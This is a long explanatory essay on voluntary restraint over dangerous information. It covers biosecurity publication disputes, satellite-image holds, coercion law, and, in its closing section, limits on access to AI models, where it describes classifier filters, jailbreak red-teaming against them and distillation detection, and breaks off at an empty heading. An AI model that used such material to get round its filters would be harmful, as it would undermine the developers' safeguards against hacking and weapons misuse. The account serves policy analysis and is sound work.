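In March 2002 Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, told federal agencies to protect "sensitive but unclassified" information that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. He did not define the term, and agencies used different definitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a 2006 report for Congress. The same month, the Pentagon circulated a draft regulation that would have extended its information controls to basic research.

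Officials could also write restrictions into research contracts. Two university associations collected 103 prepublication clauses that agencies had proposed to a sample of 20 universities over six months. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology refused contracts that required prepublication review. Besides their belief in openness, universities had a practical reason to resist, because American export rules exempt basic research only if the researchers are free to publish it. A university that accepted government review could lose the exemption, and might then need a licence to discuss controlled technology with a foreign student in its own laboratory.

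Some authors asked the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes the journal that printed the Australian paper, to let them leave out details other scientists would need to repeat their experiments. Ronald Atlas, the society's president, objected that scientists cannot check work they cannot repeat. On 23 July 2002 he asked Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, to call a meeting of life-science publishers, as Defrancesco reported in *Bioterrorism papers under scrutiny*.

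The society also began its own screening, with editors giving special review to papers on "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins that American law regulates, and to any other paper that a reviewer thought could be misused. In 2002 its journals received about 14,000 manuscripts. A little over 200 dealt with select agents, and editors referred two for further security review. Practice was slightly looser than Atlas's principle, because editors at one of the society's journals asked for changes to parts of a paper on a toxin to ease their security concerns before publishing it in March 2003.

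The society still screens papers. Software now searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, and staff work through a set of questions about possible misuse, according to Stanford's *Biorisk Management Case Study*. A flagged paper goes to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to an expert committee.

### The statement of February 2003

The meeting Atlas wanted took place at the Academy on 9 January 2003. John Marburger, the president's science adviser, told attendees that the 1985 directive was still in effect. A White House colleague said the administration would welcome clear criteria for telling dangerous results from harmless ones. Editors, scientists and officials met separately the next day, and in February they published their conclusions as the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003).

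The signatories agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, although they could not yet "capture it with lists or definitions". They also wanted papers to include enough detail for others to repeat the work. They agreed that if an editor concluded that the likely harm outweighed the benefit to society, "the paper should be modified, or not be published". The journals promised to design review procedures but did not say who should weigh the harm, or how.

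The Congressional Research Service counted 32 editors behind the statement, but only half of the 32 signatories were then editing a journal. Three of the signatories worked for the federal government, including an assistant director of the White House science office. Another was Eckard Wimmer, whose laboratory's 2002 paper on the poliovirus had helped cause the controversy.

Officials had been calling for tight restrictions since the attacks, but nobody ordered the editors to sign. Journals had largely resisted until then, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientific journals to restrict bioterrorist material*. Gottron and Shea (2013), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, another report for Congress, noted that the government was considering new laws or regulations while the editors wrote their policy. Acting first gave the editors a good chance of keeping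 control of the decision. Two months later Charles McQueary, a senior official at the new Department of Homeland Security, said that journals and scientists should set their own standards.

Few journals followed the society's example. David Resnik and colleagues at a federal health institute later surveyed 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7 per cent, or about 12, had a written policy on papers whose findings could be misused, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. About nine had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use", and another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant two methods of peer review.

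### The milk paper, 2005

The first public test came from a paper by Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, which estimated the harm that terrorists could do by poisoning the American milk supply and recommended precautions. Wein had briefed dairy industry representatives and senior officials at the health and homeland security departments in the autumn of 2004. He told the Los Angeles Times that when the officials did not get back to him, he assumed they had decided that the information was already public (*Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*).

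The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) gave the paper the special review it had promised in 2003 and planned to publish it on 25 May 2005. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the health department, then wrote to Alberts that the paper was a "roadmap for terrorists" and urged the Academy not to release it, according to RCFP's *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report* (2005). PNAS postponed publication while the two sides talked. McCook reported in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all* that the journal published the paper on 28 June "as originally accepted".

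Alberts explained the decision in an editorial. He wrote that withholding the paper would not keep the information that mattered to terrorists from them, because anyone could find it on the internet. He argued that publication would let other scientists correct and improve the analysis, and would reach many people who could use the findings but would never see a report limited to a few officials.

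The health department still disagreed, but a spokesman conceded that it could not block the release of unclassified data. Another spokesman, Marc Wolfson, said the danger lay in how the paper packaged the information. Sean Gorman's fibre map, also built from public sources, had raised the same worry two years earlier. Alberts's point about the internet doesn't fully answer that worry, because a finished analysis saves an attacker the work of assembling one. His argument about reaching more people was stronger, because officials had heard the findings privately months before and had not followed up with Wein. Wein hoped that publication would put pressure on them and on the food industry.

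In *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005), Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, said the dispute had shown that the 2003 statement was "not sufficient" and that she wanted real guidelines for editors. By then the government had created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which was due to hold its first meeting two days after the disputed paper appeared. The board has up to 25 voting members from outside the government, and it can only advise.

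That October the health secretary asked the board about a paper that *Science* was about to print on the 1918 influenza virus. The members voted unanimously for publication, with an editorial about the risks and benefits. Some observers considered this a successful first use of the board, while others complained that the review had come so late.

### The bird-flu papers, 2011 and 2012

The board recommended in 2007 that researchers and their institutions check projects for possible misuse from the start, but by 2011 the government still had no working system for this. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American medical research, had funded two groups studying H5N1, a bird-flu virus that often kills the people it infects but seldom passes between them. Both groups found ways it could spread more easily among mammals. The NIH learned how sensitive the results were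 only when the researchers submitted them to journals.

Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to the British journal *Nature*. The existence of the results was already public by then, because Fouchier had announced his at a conference. He called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

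The board began reviewing both papers in October 2011 and concluded that full publication would do more harm than good. In December, on the board's advice, the health department asked the authors and editors to publish the general findings without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board also urged the government to create a secure way to give those details to people with a legitimate need.

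The editors would follow the first recommendation only if the government acted on the second. Alberts, who had defended the milk paper in 2005, was now the editor of *Science*. He said the journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced an open plan for supplying the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Both journals held the papers back during the talks, though no one had ordered them to.

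On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. The health department said that American agencies would observe it too. The pause applied to the research and did not settle what the journals should print. The researchers extended it and ended it in January 2013.

The World Health Organization (WHO) convened a small group of influenza and public health experts in Geneva in February 2012. The group favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public, and supported a longer pause. The health department did not change its position at once. But new information about the experiments had emerged at the meeting, so the NIH asked the authors to revise their papers and the board to review them again.

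The board met on 29 and 30 March, heard a classified briefing and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing a revised version of Fouchier's. The majority concluded that the data did not pose an immediate threat and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, wrote to the NIH that a flawed process had produced flawed decisions. The NIH disputed this. Outsiders can't judge who was right, because some of the evidence was secret and the board did not say how much weight it gave each reason.

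The health department accepted the new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in its issue of 22 June. The request for redaction had delayed the first paper by about four and a half months and the second by about six, which gave governments and scientists time to argue about the risk. *Nature* had commissioned its own risk assessment, and its editors stressed that no outside recommendation bound them.

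### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government. European Union rules control the export of certain dangerous microbes and of technical information about them, and Dutch officials decided that the rules covered sending his revised manuscript to *Science* in the United States. Fouchier and his employer argued that the rules exempt basic research. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012.

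The medical center later went to court to establish that such papers need no licence. A Dutch court ruled for the government in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether a licence was required.

The licence requirement was the strongest legal power anyone used in the affair, and it belonged to a country that had neither funded the work nor published it. The American board's advice was not binding, but Fouchier would have risked prosecution if he had sent his manuscript abroad without the licence. The rule also made no distinction between emailing an editor privately and publishing to the world.

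### Why nobody built a way to share the details

The health department tried to design a system for giving the redacted details to approved people, but decided it was infeasible for these two papers. Gregory Breit's committee had done something similar in 1940, when it sent sensitive fission papers to a limited number of researchers. But only a few dozen physicists, mostly in one country, needed those papers, and many of them knew one another. Bird flu had infected people in at least 15 countries by 2013, and health officials in any of them could reasonably ask for the details.

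Someone would have had to decide who qualified for access. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no body had that authority because one of the laboratories was Dutch and one of the journals was based in Britain. Journals were poorly placed to decide themselves because their business is to distribute papers. In May 2012, *Nature*'s editors announced that they would not consider limiting access to select recipients in future.

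American policy was also an obstacle. The 1985 directive allowed only open publication or classification, and *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that classification was impractical for work already done in ordinary laboratories. Officials could ask for redaction, but if they made security review a condition of funding, the research could lose its exemption from export controls. American scientists might then have needed licences to share the details with the foreign health officials the system was meant to serve.

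Countries where the virus circulates had reason to object too. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, they supply influenza virus samples to foreign laboratories and receive a share of the benefits of the research. Some might have seen redaction as a breach of that agreement and stopped sending samples. The WHO's experts expected this to damage preparations for a pandemic, so redaction could have increased one pandemic risk while reducing another.

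Even a working system would have had trouble keeping the details secret. Approved scientists would have discussed them at seminars, and anyone who built on them would have wanted to publish the result. Gottron and Shea listed the open questions, including who would store the information, how to vet researchers who entered the field later and what penalty would deter leaks. They thought that enough federal money might overcome these problems. The government already vetted scientists who wanted to handle select agents, so it had a model for checking credentials, but information is harder to secure than a physical sample.

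The institutions involved had to solve all these problems in the few months that two journals were willing to wait, and none had started before the papers arrived. Much of the damage came from spotting the risk late. If the NIH had recognised it when awarding the grants, it could have settled the terms of publication with the researchers before there was anything to redact.

### From journals to funders

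The American government drew much the same conclusion. On 28 March 2012, the day before the board's second meeting, it told agencies to review the life-science research they funded. They had to look for seven types of experiment on specified microbes and toxins, and agree with the researchers on ways to reduce any risk. If that was not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it. The NIH checked 785 projects that used the listed microbes or toxins and judged that ten raised concern, seven of which involved influenza.

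In October 2014 the White House went further and paused new funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for research that might create a pandemic virus. A broader policy followed in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it and suspended federal funding for what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a microbe more harmful in specified ways.

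The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dates from 20 July 2026. Agencies may no longer fund research that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function work. A project that might come close to the definition needs a recommendation from a new independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the body may check up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Researchers who unexpectedly produce a prohibited result must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to report it, they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

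Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they have done so and the review system is running.

The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund.

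Funding restrictions can prevent a dangerous result from being produced, which editors cannot do, but they apply only to those who take the money. A laboratory with no federal support is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures and warned that refusing may affect its chances of federal funding later. Officials are studying whether to regulate private research. The ban also excludes purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity on a government list takes part. An interagency group will monitor research that combines biology with AI.

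Journals remain free to decide for themselves. The policy suggests that they consider review procedures for risky papers, and requires federally funded authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. Editors have seldom used this freedom to refuse risky papers. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, a 2021 review, covers the best-known disputes, including those over the 1918 virus, the bird-flu papers and a later paper on horsepox. In each, the journals and their advisers ended up favouring publication. In several less prominent cases editors have persuaded authors to alter or remove details, but mostly they have asked for more information about safety and printed the paper in full.

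There is also no agreed way to share information that editors remove from papers. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* was still recommending secure platforms that would give vetted researchers access to high-risk data and record who used it.

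## Who decided, how long restraint lasted and whether it worked

*Science* and *Nature* held the bird-flu papers for months, while the *Physical Review* kept the discovery of plutonium out of print for five years. The table lists these and the other cases by date. It leaves out measures required by law, such as the secrecy orders on cipher inventions, the Dutch export licence and Ukraine's roaming block. It also omits the American government's 2025 suspension of Ukraine's access to images, which limited only the government's own programme.

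| Case | Who asked | Who decided | Form | How long | What ended it | Substitute supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Szilard and Weisskopf | Each laboratory | Delay in printing | About a month | Paris published | The Paris laboratory |
| Fission papers, 1940–46 | Breit | Journal editors, advised by his committee | Papers held, copies to a few researchers | Five years for the plutonium papers | End of the war | None in print |
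| Atomic press code, 1943–45 | Office of Censorship | Newspaper editors | Silence on listed subjects | Just over two years | Hiroshima | None in print |
| Cryptography review, from 1981 | NSA | Authors | Prepublication review | At least 15 years | No formal end | Researchers abroad |
| Xerox cipher paper, 1989 | NSA, according to Xerox | Xerox | Refusal to publish | Unclear | Gilmore posted a copy | Copies already in circulation |
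| Afghanistan images, 2001 | Disputed | Space Imaging and the Pentagon | Exclusive contract | Two months | Pentagon let it lapse | ImageSat, coarser and later |
| Fibre map, 2003 | Officials and bankers | Gorman and his university | Details left out | Open-ended | Not ended | Public records |
| Milk paper, 2005 | US health department | *PNAS* | Postponement | 34 days | Journal published it unchanged | Material online |
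| Bird-flu papers, 2011–12 | US health department | Editors of *Science* and *Nature* | Papers held during talks | Four and a half and six months | Advisory board reversed itself | None |
| Traffic in Ukraine, 2022 | Unclear | Google | Live layer hidden | Unclear | Unclear | None close |
| Starlink in Crimea and Kherson, 2022 | No known request | Musk | Service refused or cut | Unclear | Unclear | None comparable |
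| Traffic in Israel and Gaza, 2023 | Israeli military | Google and Apple | Live layer hidden | Unclear | Unclear | None close |
| Gaza images, 2023 | No documented request | Planet and Maxar | Delay, sharpest images removed | Unclear | No public end | Copernicus, less sharp |
| Ukraine images, 2024 | Ukraine's defence ministry | Unnamed company | Undisclosed | Tied to martial law | No reported end | Chinese firms, allegedly |
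| Starlink approved list, 2026 | Ukraine | SpaceX | Only registered terminals work | Since February 2026 | No reported end | None comparable |
| Iran war images, 2026 | US government | Planet | Delay, then indefinite hold | Nine months by December | Partly lifted from July | Airbus, Chinese firms, Iran's own |
| Copernicus images, 2026 | US government, for the Gulf of Oman | European Union | 24-hour delay | Since 28 March | No reported end | Commercial sellers |
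| Starshield, 2026 | White House, according to unnamed officials | Disputed | Speed limit | Ten days, then again from November | Unexplained | None comparable |

An outsider usually asked for restraint, but the holder of the information usually made the final decision. The clearest success is the Starlink list, which cut off an army that had no comparable service. Where a substitute existed, withholding at best delayed the other side or left it with less detail. The table probably makes restraint look less effective than it is, because a well-kept secret would not have appeared in the newspapers or archives.

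### When a request stops being voluntary

When officials pressure a private company to suppress speech, American courts consider whether a legal order existed and also what a reasonable recipient would have understood the officials to mean.

The Supreme Court took this approach in 1963, in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*. A state commission on young people's morals had sent a book distributor lists of titles it found objectionable. The commission could not punish anyone, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. It also gave the lists to local police, and an officer visited the distributor to check its response. The distributor stopped selling the books, and the Court held that this compliance was "not voluntary".

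The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same reasoning to favours. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously agreed that this, if true, would be coercion. A plaintiff must describe conduct that "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" in order to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the official's power, the words used and how the recipient reacted. An official who breaks this rule may still avoid damages, and the Court left Vullo's claim of immunity to the appeals court, which upheld it in 2025.

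Four weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made such cases harder to bring. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials who urged platforms to act against false claims about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. They needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted their posts on it. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had started doing so before officials sent most of their messages. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

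If a newsroom sued the government over Planet's indefinite hold of April 2026, it could point to the government's power over Planet as licensing authority and customer. The justices in *Vullo* said that the more direct an official's authority, the less free a recipient will feel to ignore a request, but they were describing a regulator who could investigate and fine. The official's power did not come from being the firm's customer in any of the three cases. Losing a customer's business may hurt a firm more than a fine, but companies face that risk with every large buyer.

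The wording of the request would help the government in court, because Planet's email said that officials had asked firms to act "voluntarily". No threat has come to light, but a threat need not be explicit, and Planet had warned investors that a government might cut back its business. That warning shows what Planet feared, but a court would want evidence that officials had encouraged the fear.

The newsroom would also struggle to show that the government caused the restrictions, the problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. Planet had begun delaying images a month before its April email. Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* reports Planet's statement that its March decision did not result from a government request or pressure. Officials could use that statement to argue that the company had acted on its own judgment. The government would also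 say that it wanted to protect troops, not to suppress anyone's views.

Even the right to sue would be in doubt. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* also claimed a right to hear others' speech, but the Court limited this to listeners with a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". According to the EFF, a digital rights group, they must at least identify particular acts of censorship that harmed them. A newsroom with a subscription could probably do that by listing the images it had paid for but not received. But an order against officials might not restore access to the images, because Planet could keep its policy. Planet could more easily show that officials had pressed it, but it has little reason to sue the government, a major customer.

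On the public evidence, the newsroom would probably lose. A request is not coercive just because it comes from a large customer. For it to be coercion, an official with power over the firm would have to suggest, even indirectly, that the firm would lose something by refusing. Gilmore's account of the Xerox paper would come close if true, because he said the NSA had threatened to take its unrelated purchases elsewhere. Courts have acknowledged that the line between persuasion and coercion is not always clear, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and they often have to examine all the circumstances.

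### Four explanations for how long restraint lasts

The number of people who hold the information is probably a better guide to whether restraint works than to how long it lasts. One would expect restraint to last longer when there are few holders, because officials have fewer people to persuade. Breit's committee fits this, since it had to persuade only a few editors, but two other cases do not. Planet's limits on images of the Iran war were still in force after nine months, although several other suppliers had similar pictures. A firm can go on withholding pictures that its rivals sell, as long as it can bear the lost business. Szilard's 1939 plan failed within weeks despite involving only a few laboratories.

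More countries are acquiring imaging satellites. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, counts five that Pakistan launched in sixteen months and five radar satellites operated by Space42, an Emirati company, which can record details 25 centimetres wide. But a new owner may still depend on others. Finland's ICEYE helped to build the Emirati satellites, and Finland belongs to the European Union, which has already delayed images at Washington's request. Washington has also warned allies against relying on Chinese satellite services, according to a leaked State Department memo reported by The National (2026).

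Dependence on a government customer may also explain why some restraint lasts. This fits Planet well, since its growth depends on governments and its limits have outlasted the spring fighting. The cryptography review is an exception, because it ran for at least fifteen years although the NSA bought nothing from most of the authors. A large customer may also want companies to publish, as in 2022, when the American government encouraged satellite companies to publish pictures of Russian forces. So what the customer wants at the time matters as much as how much it buys.

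Restrictions can last a long time even when the information they cover goes out of date quickly. The EU delayed each picture by only 24 hours, but the policy had no end date and was still delaying pictures seven months after it began. Google's traffic layer is a clearer example, because Google announced no date for restoring it in Ukraine. The short life of the information may even make restrictions last longer, because a short delay inconveniences most users so little that few of them demand its end.

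Holders may also restrain themselves to avoid a law. The NSA's review began after Inman warned that the agency would seek legislation, and Planet has operated under the threat of shutter control from the start. Breit's committee is an exception, since nobody had threatened the journals with a law. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act four months after the *Physical Review* printed the plutonium papers.

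Economists have studied the effect of such threats mainly in cases of pollution. In 2000 John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model in which companies clean up just enough that campaigning for a law is not worth the public's trouble. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, and found in American data that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where membership had grown.

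Promises without penalties have a poorer record. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported that members of Responsible Care, a programme American chemical companies set up after the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster, improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable non-members. The life-science journals' 2003 statement also carried no penalties, and few journals later had a written policy on risky papers.

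Explicit threats can also weaken cooperation. In a 2010 study of American factories subject to air pollution law, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that factories kept their promises to police themselves more often when regulators inspected them heavily, and less often when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of punishment. This suggests that officials who want lasting cooperation should check compliance more and threaten less.

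The comparison with pollution has limits. A factory that cuts its emissions to head off a law usually benefits its neighbours, but a satellite company that withholds images for the same reason satisfies officials at the expense of its other customers, who take no part in the discussions. The company may also withhold more than the law would require, because a request can be broader than a directive.

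Restraint also does not always prevent a law. In July 2026, more than four months after Planet's first delay, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said its bill would "enforce restrictions" on contractors that make sensitive images public. That sounds stronger than later accounts of the bill, which describe a request for a plan. Payload concluded that the bill would effectively end satellite operators' ability to regulate themselves.

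None of the four explanations is sufficient on its own. In these cases, the simplest guide to how long restraint lasts is whether somebody has to act to continue it. The Pentagon had to renew and pay for its monopoly on the Ikonos images, and it stopped doing so after two months. Planet's hold and the EU's delay continue until somebody lifts them. An end date helps only if people respect it. The NSA's review began as a two-year trial, and nobody formally closed it.

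### Restraint without published rules

Critics of the Iran war limits argue that, without published rules, firms can end up hiding embarrassing information as easily as dangerous information. An official could send the same request to protect a radar or to conceal its destruction, and an outsider could not tell which was the reason.

Officials can reply that a rule may reveal the secret it protects. When the EU published the coordinates of its restricted zone in the Gulf of Oman, it also told Iran where ships might be. The wartime request not to mention uranium had the same drawback. Officials can also say that their motives do not matter if the measure protects troops.

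The risk of giving away a location justifies withholding coordinates, but not keeping everything else secret. Officials could publish the grounds for a request, the longest time it can last without renewal and the name of someone who hears complaints. The NSA's 1981 scheme came close to this, with its promised explanations and its appeal panel. Officials could also release the exact boundaries once the danger had passed.

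The reply about motives is weaker because motives affect how far a restriction spreads. The hold on pictures of Iran's own damaged sites suggests this. Written reasons would let a court or legislature check whether a restriction had spread too far. Without them, lawmakers have to look for evidence afterwards. In October 2026, for example, four American senators asked SpaceX for records of the limits on Ukraine's service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Seek SpaceX Records on Reported Ukraine Satellite Limits* (2026).

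The House bill might not settle the matter. The committee's summary refers to "sensitive imagery that could harm national security", which could cover a picture of a missile battery or of an embarrassing mistake. A spokesperson for ICEYE told Payload that commercial operators needed "a seat at the table" in designing the oversight. Newsrooms and aid groups could ask for the same with more reason, because companies can at least negotiate over what they lose.

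### Journalists, researchers and armies

The other main criticism is that restraint hurts journalists and researchers more than armies, because an army can buy or take its own images. Columbro (2026), in *Se si spengono i satelliti*, writes that after a disputed strike a newsroom can either report official claims with a warning that they are unverified, or investigate, which often requires satellite images. Without those images, the newsroom can often report only the official claims.

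The losses extend beyond reporting on Iran. CJR reported that Airwars had used Planet's images to identify the Israeli vehicles probably responsible for the 2023 attack in Lebanon that killed the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah. Abdel-Ghani lists other work at risk, including monitoring Iran's nuclear programme and checking the safety of refugee camps. Meanwhile, Iran could give the press its own images, and the Washington Post used 128 from Iranian state-affiliated media to count damage at American bases, according to Kelevitch.

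The best public evidence for the other side concerns a different supplier. *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of U.S. Military Assets to China* (House Select Committee on China, April 2026) sets out a letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, to the defence secretary. Moolenaar wrote that MizarVision had published labelled images of aircraft at a base and that Iran had later destroyed aircraft of the same types in a precise strike. To find the source of the images, the committee tracked four Airbus satellites over 48 hours and looked for moments when one was in position, could point its camera at the base and had enough daylight.

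The committee concluded that Airbus was the most plausible source. Its method can show that Airbus could have taken the pictures, but not that Airbus sold them to MizarVision or that Iran used them. If the committee is right, the danger is real, because commercial images can help an army kill people. But the images would have come from a European company through a Chinese one, so Planet's hold could not have stopped them.

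The public evidence may also exaggerate the imbalance. Journalists write about the stories they cannot do, but an attack that failed for lack of a recent image leaves no public trace, and a general who knows of one may be unable to say so. Critics can still fairly ask for more evidence the longer a restriction lasts, because each extra month adds to researchers' losses and protects fewer moving targets.

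The criticism is much weaker for services. The Starlink list and the hidden traffic layers did little harm to most legitimate users. But with satellite images, a company cannot easily hide a base from Iran without hiding it from everyone else, unless it decides case by case which newsrooms may see it.

Some researchers want a supplier that officials cannot press to withhold images. Bill Greer's nonprofit, Common Space, plans a satellite for humanitarian groups and journalists. It would need a home outside American jurisdiction, safeguards against misuse and the money to build and launch it. Free government images may also become harder to rely on. CJR reports that the Trump administration has defunded the next mission of Landsat, the long-running American Earth-imaging programme, and told NASA to study whether commercial providers could take it over. That would leave researchers more dependent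 on companies that officials can ask to withhold images.

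## Limits on access to AI models, set against the earlier cases

An AI developer can choose whether to keep control of a model after releasing it. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. A developer that publishes the weights gives up control of the model, much as a satellite company cannot recall a picture that a customer has downloaded. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it handles every request itself and can refuse a request or drop a customer, just as SpaceX can switch off a Starlink terminal at any moment.

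In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, a British researcher on AI governance, argued for keeping models on the developer's servers. Until then, people in the field had mostly debated whether to publish code and models, much as editors debate whether to publish papers. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, and people can use it without having a copy. A developer that offers this kind of access has to limit what users do with the model and stop them from altering or copying it.

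A developer that keeps a model's weights private can control access to its capabilities by releasing the model in stages, giving vetted users abilities that others lack, or running filters that refuse risky requests or pass them to a weaker model. Developers can also leave details out of their published research, which makes it harder for others to reproduce their work.

### GPT-2, 2019

In 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, released its GPT-2 model in stages. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text in fluent English, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. On 14 February it published a small version with 124 million parameters and held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. Before the full release, it let a few universities study the larger versions.

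On 22 August, before the last stage of OpenAI's release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a model the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI had described its method in a paper, so anyone with that much money could repeat the training. Like John Gilmore with the Xerox cipher paper, the students had not promised anyone that they would hold back. By then, OpenAI's restriction had kept a model of that size from the public for 189 days.

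In November OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That doesn't settle whether the caution was necessary, because a full-size model had been public for only 75 days. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, April 2026

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, faced the same suspicion over its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that Anthropic used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws that the developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

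Anthropic restricted the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use. The partners were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said it was discussing the model with American officials but mentioned no request to withhold it, so the decision was probably its own.

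*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as a "differential access program". It differs from Planet's managed access in whom it helps, because an insurer that receives a satellite picture learns something for itself, whereas a repair Microsoft makes to Windows protects everyone who installs the update. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed with the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

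Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, because an attacker needs both.

The group combined about fifteen tests of exploiting flaws into one index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some comparisons had made the two look equal because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute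 (AISI), a government body, also reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the better model from that of the extra money. When the maintainers of the heavily audited software curl tried the model, they got one minor flaw and four false alarms. They had already used other AI scanners, and their lead developer saw no sign that Mythos Preview did much better. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's clearest gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. So the April restriction probably denied attackers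 more help with writing exploits than with finding flaws.

### Fable 5 and its filters

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong filters, while Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the filters on hacking. By then the company had kept this class of model from the public for 63 days.

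Fable 5's filters are smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check each exchange. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The filters also look for distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. A developer has to watch for distillation for much the same reason that a satellite company worries about customers republishing its pictures.

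Filters that catch nearly every harmful request also stop many harmless ones. Suppose users send a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and a filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones but wrongly stops 3 per cent of the rest. It will stop 99 harmful requests and about 30,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 300 stopped requests is harmful. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, reasoning that a jailbreak, a trick for getting past the filters, would then more often unlock something harmless.

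Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities, and found none. The British institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic conceded that it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and started keeping data from business customers' use of these models for 30 days so that it could trace attempts.

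### The order of 12 June

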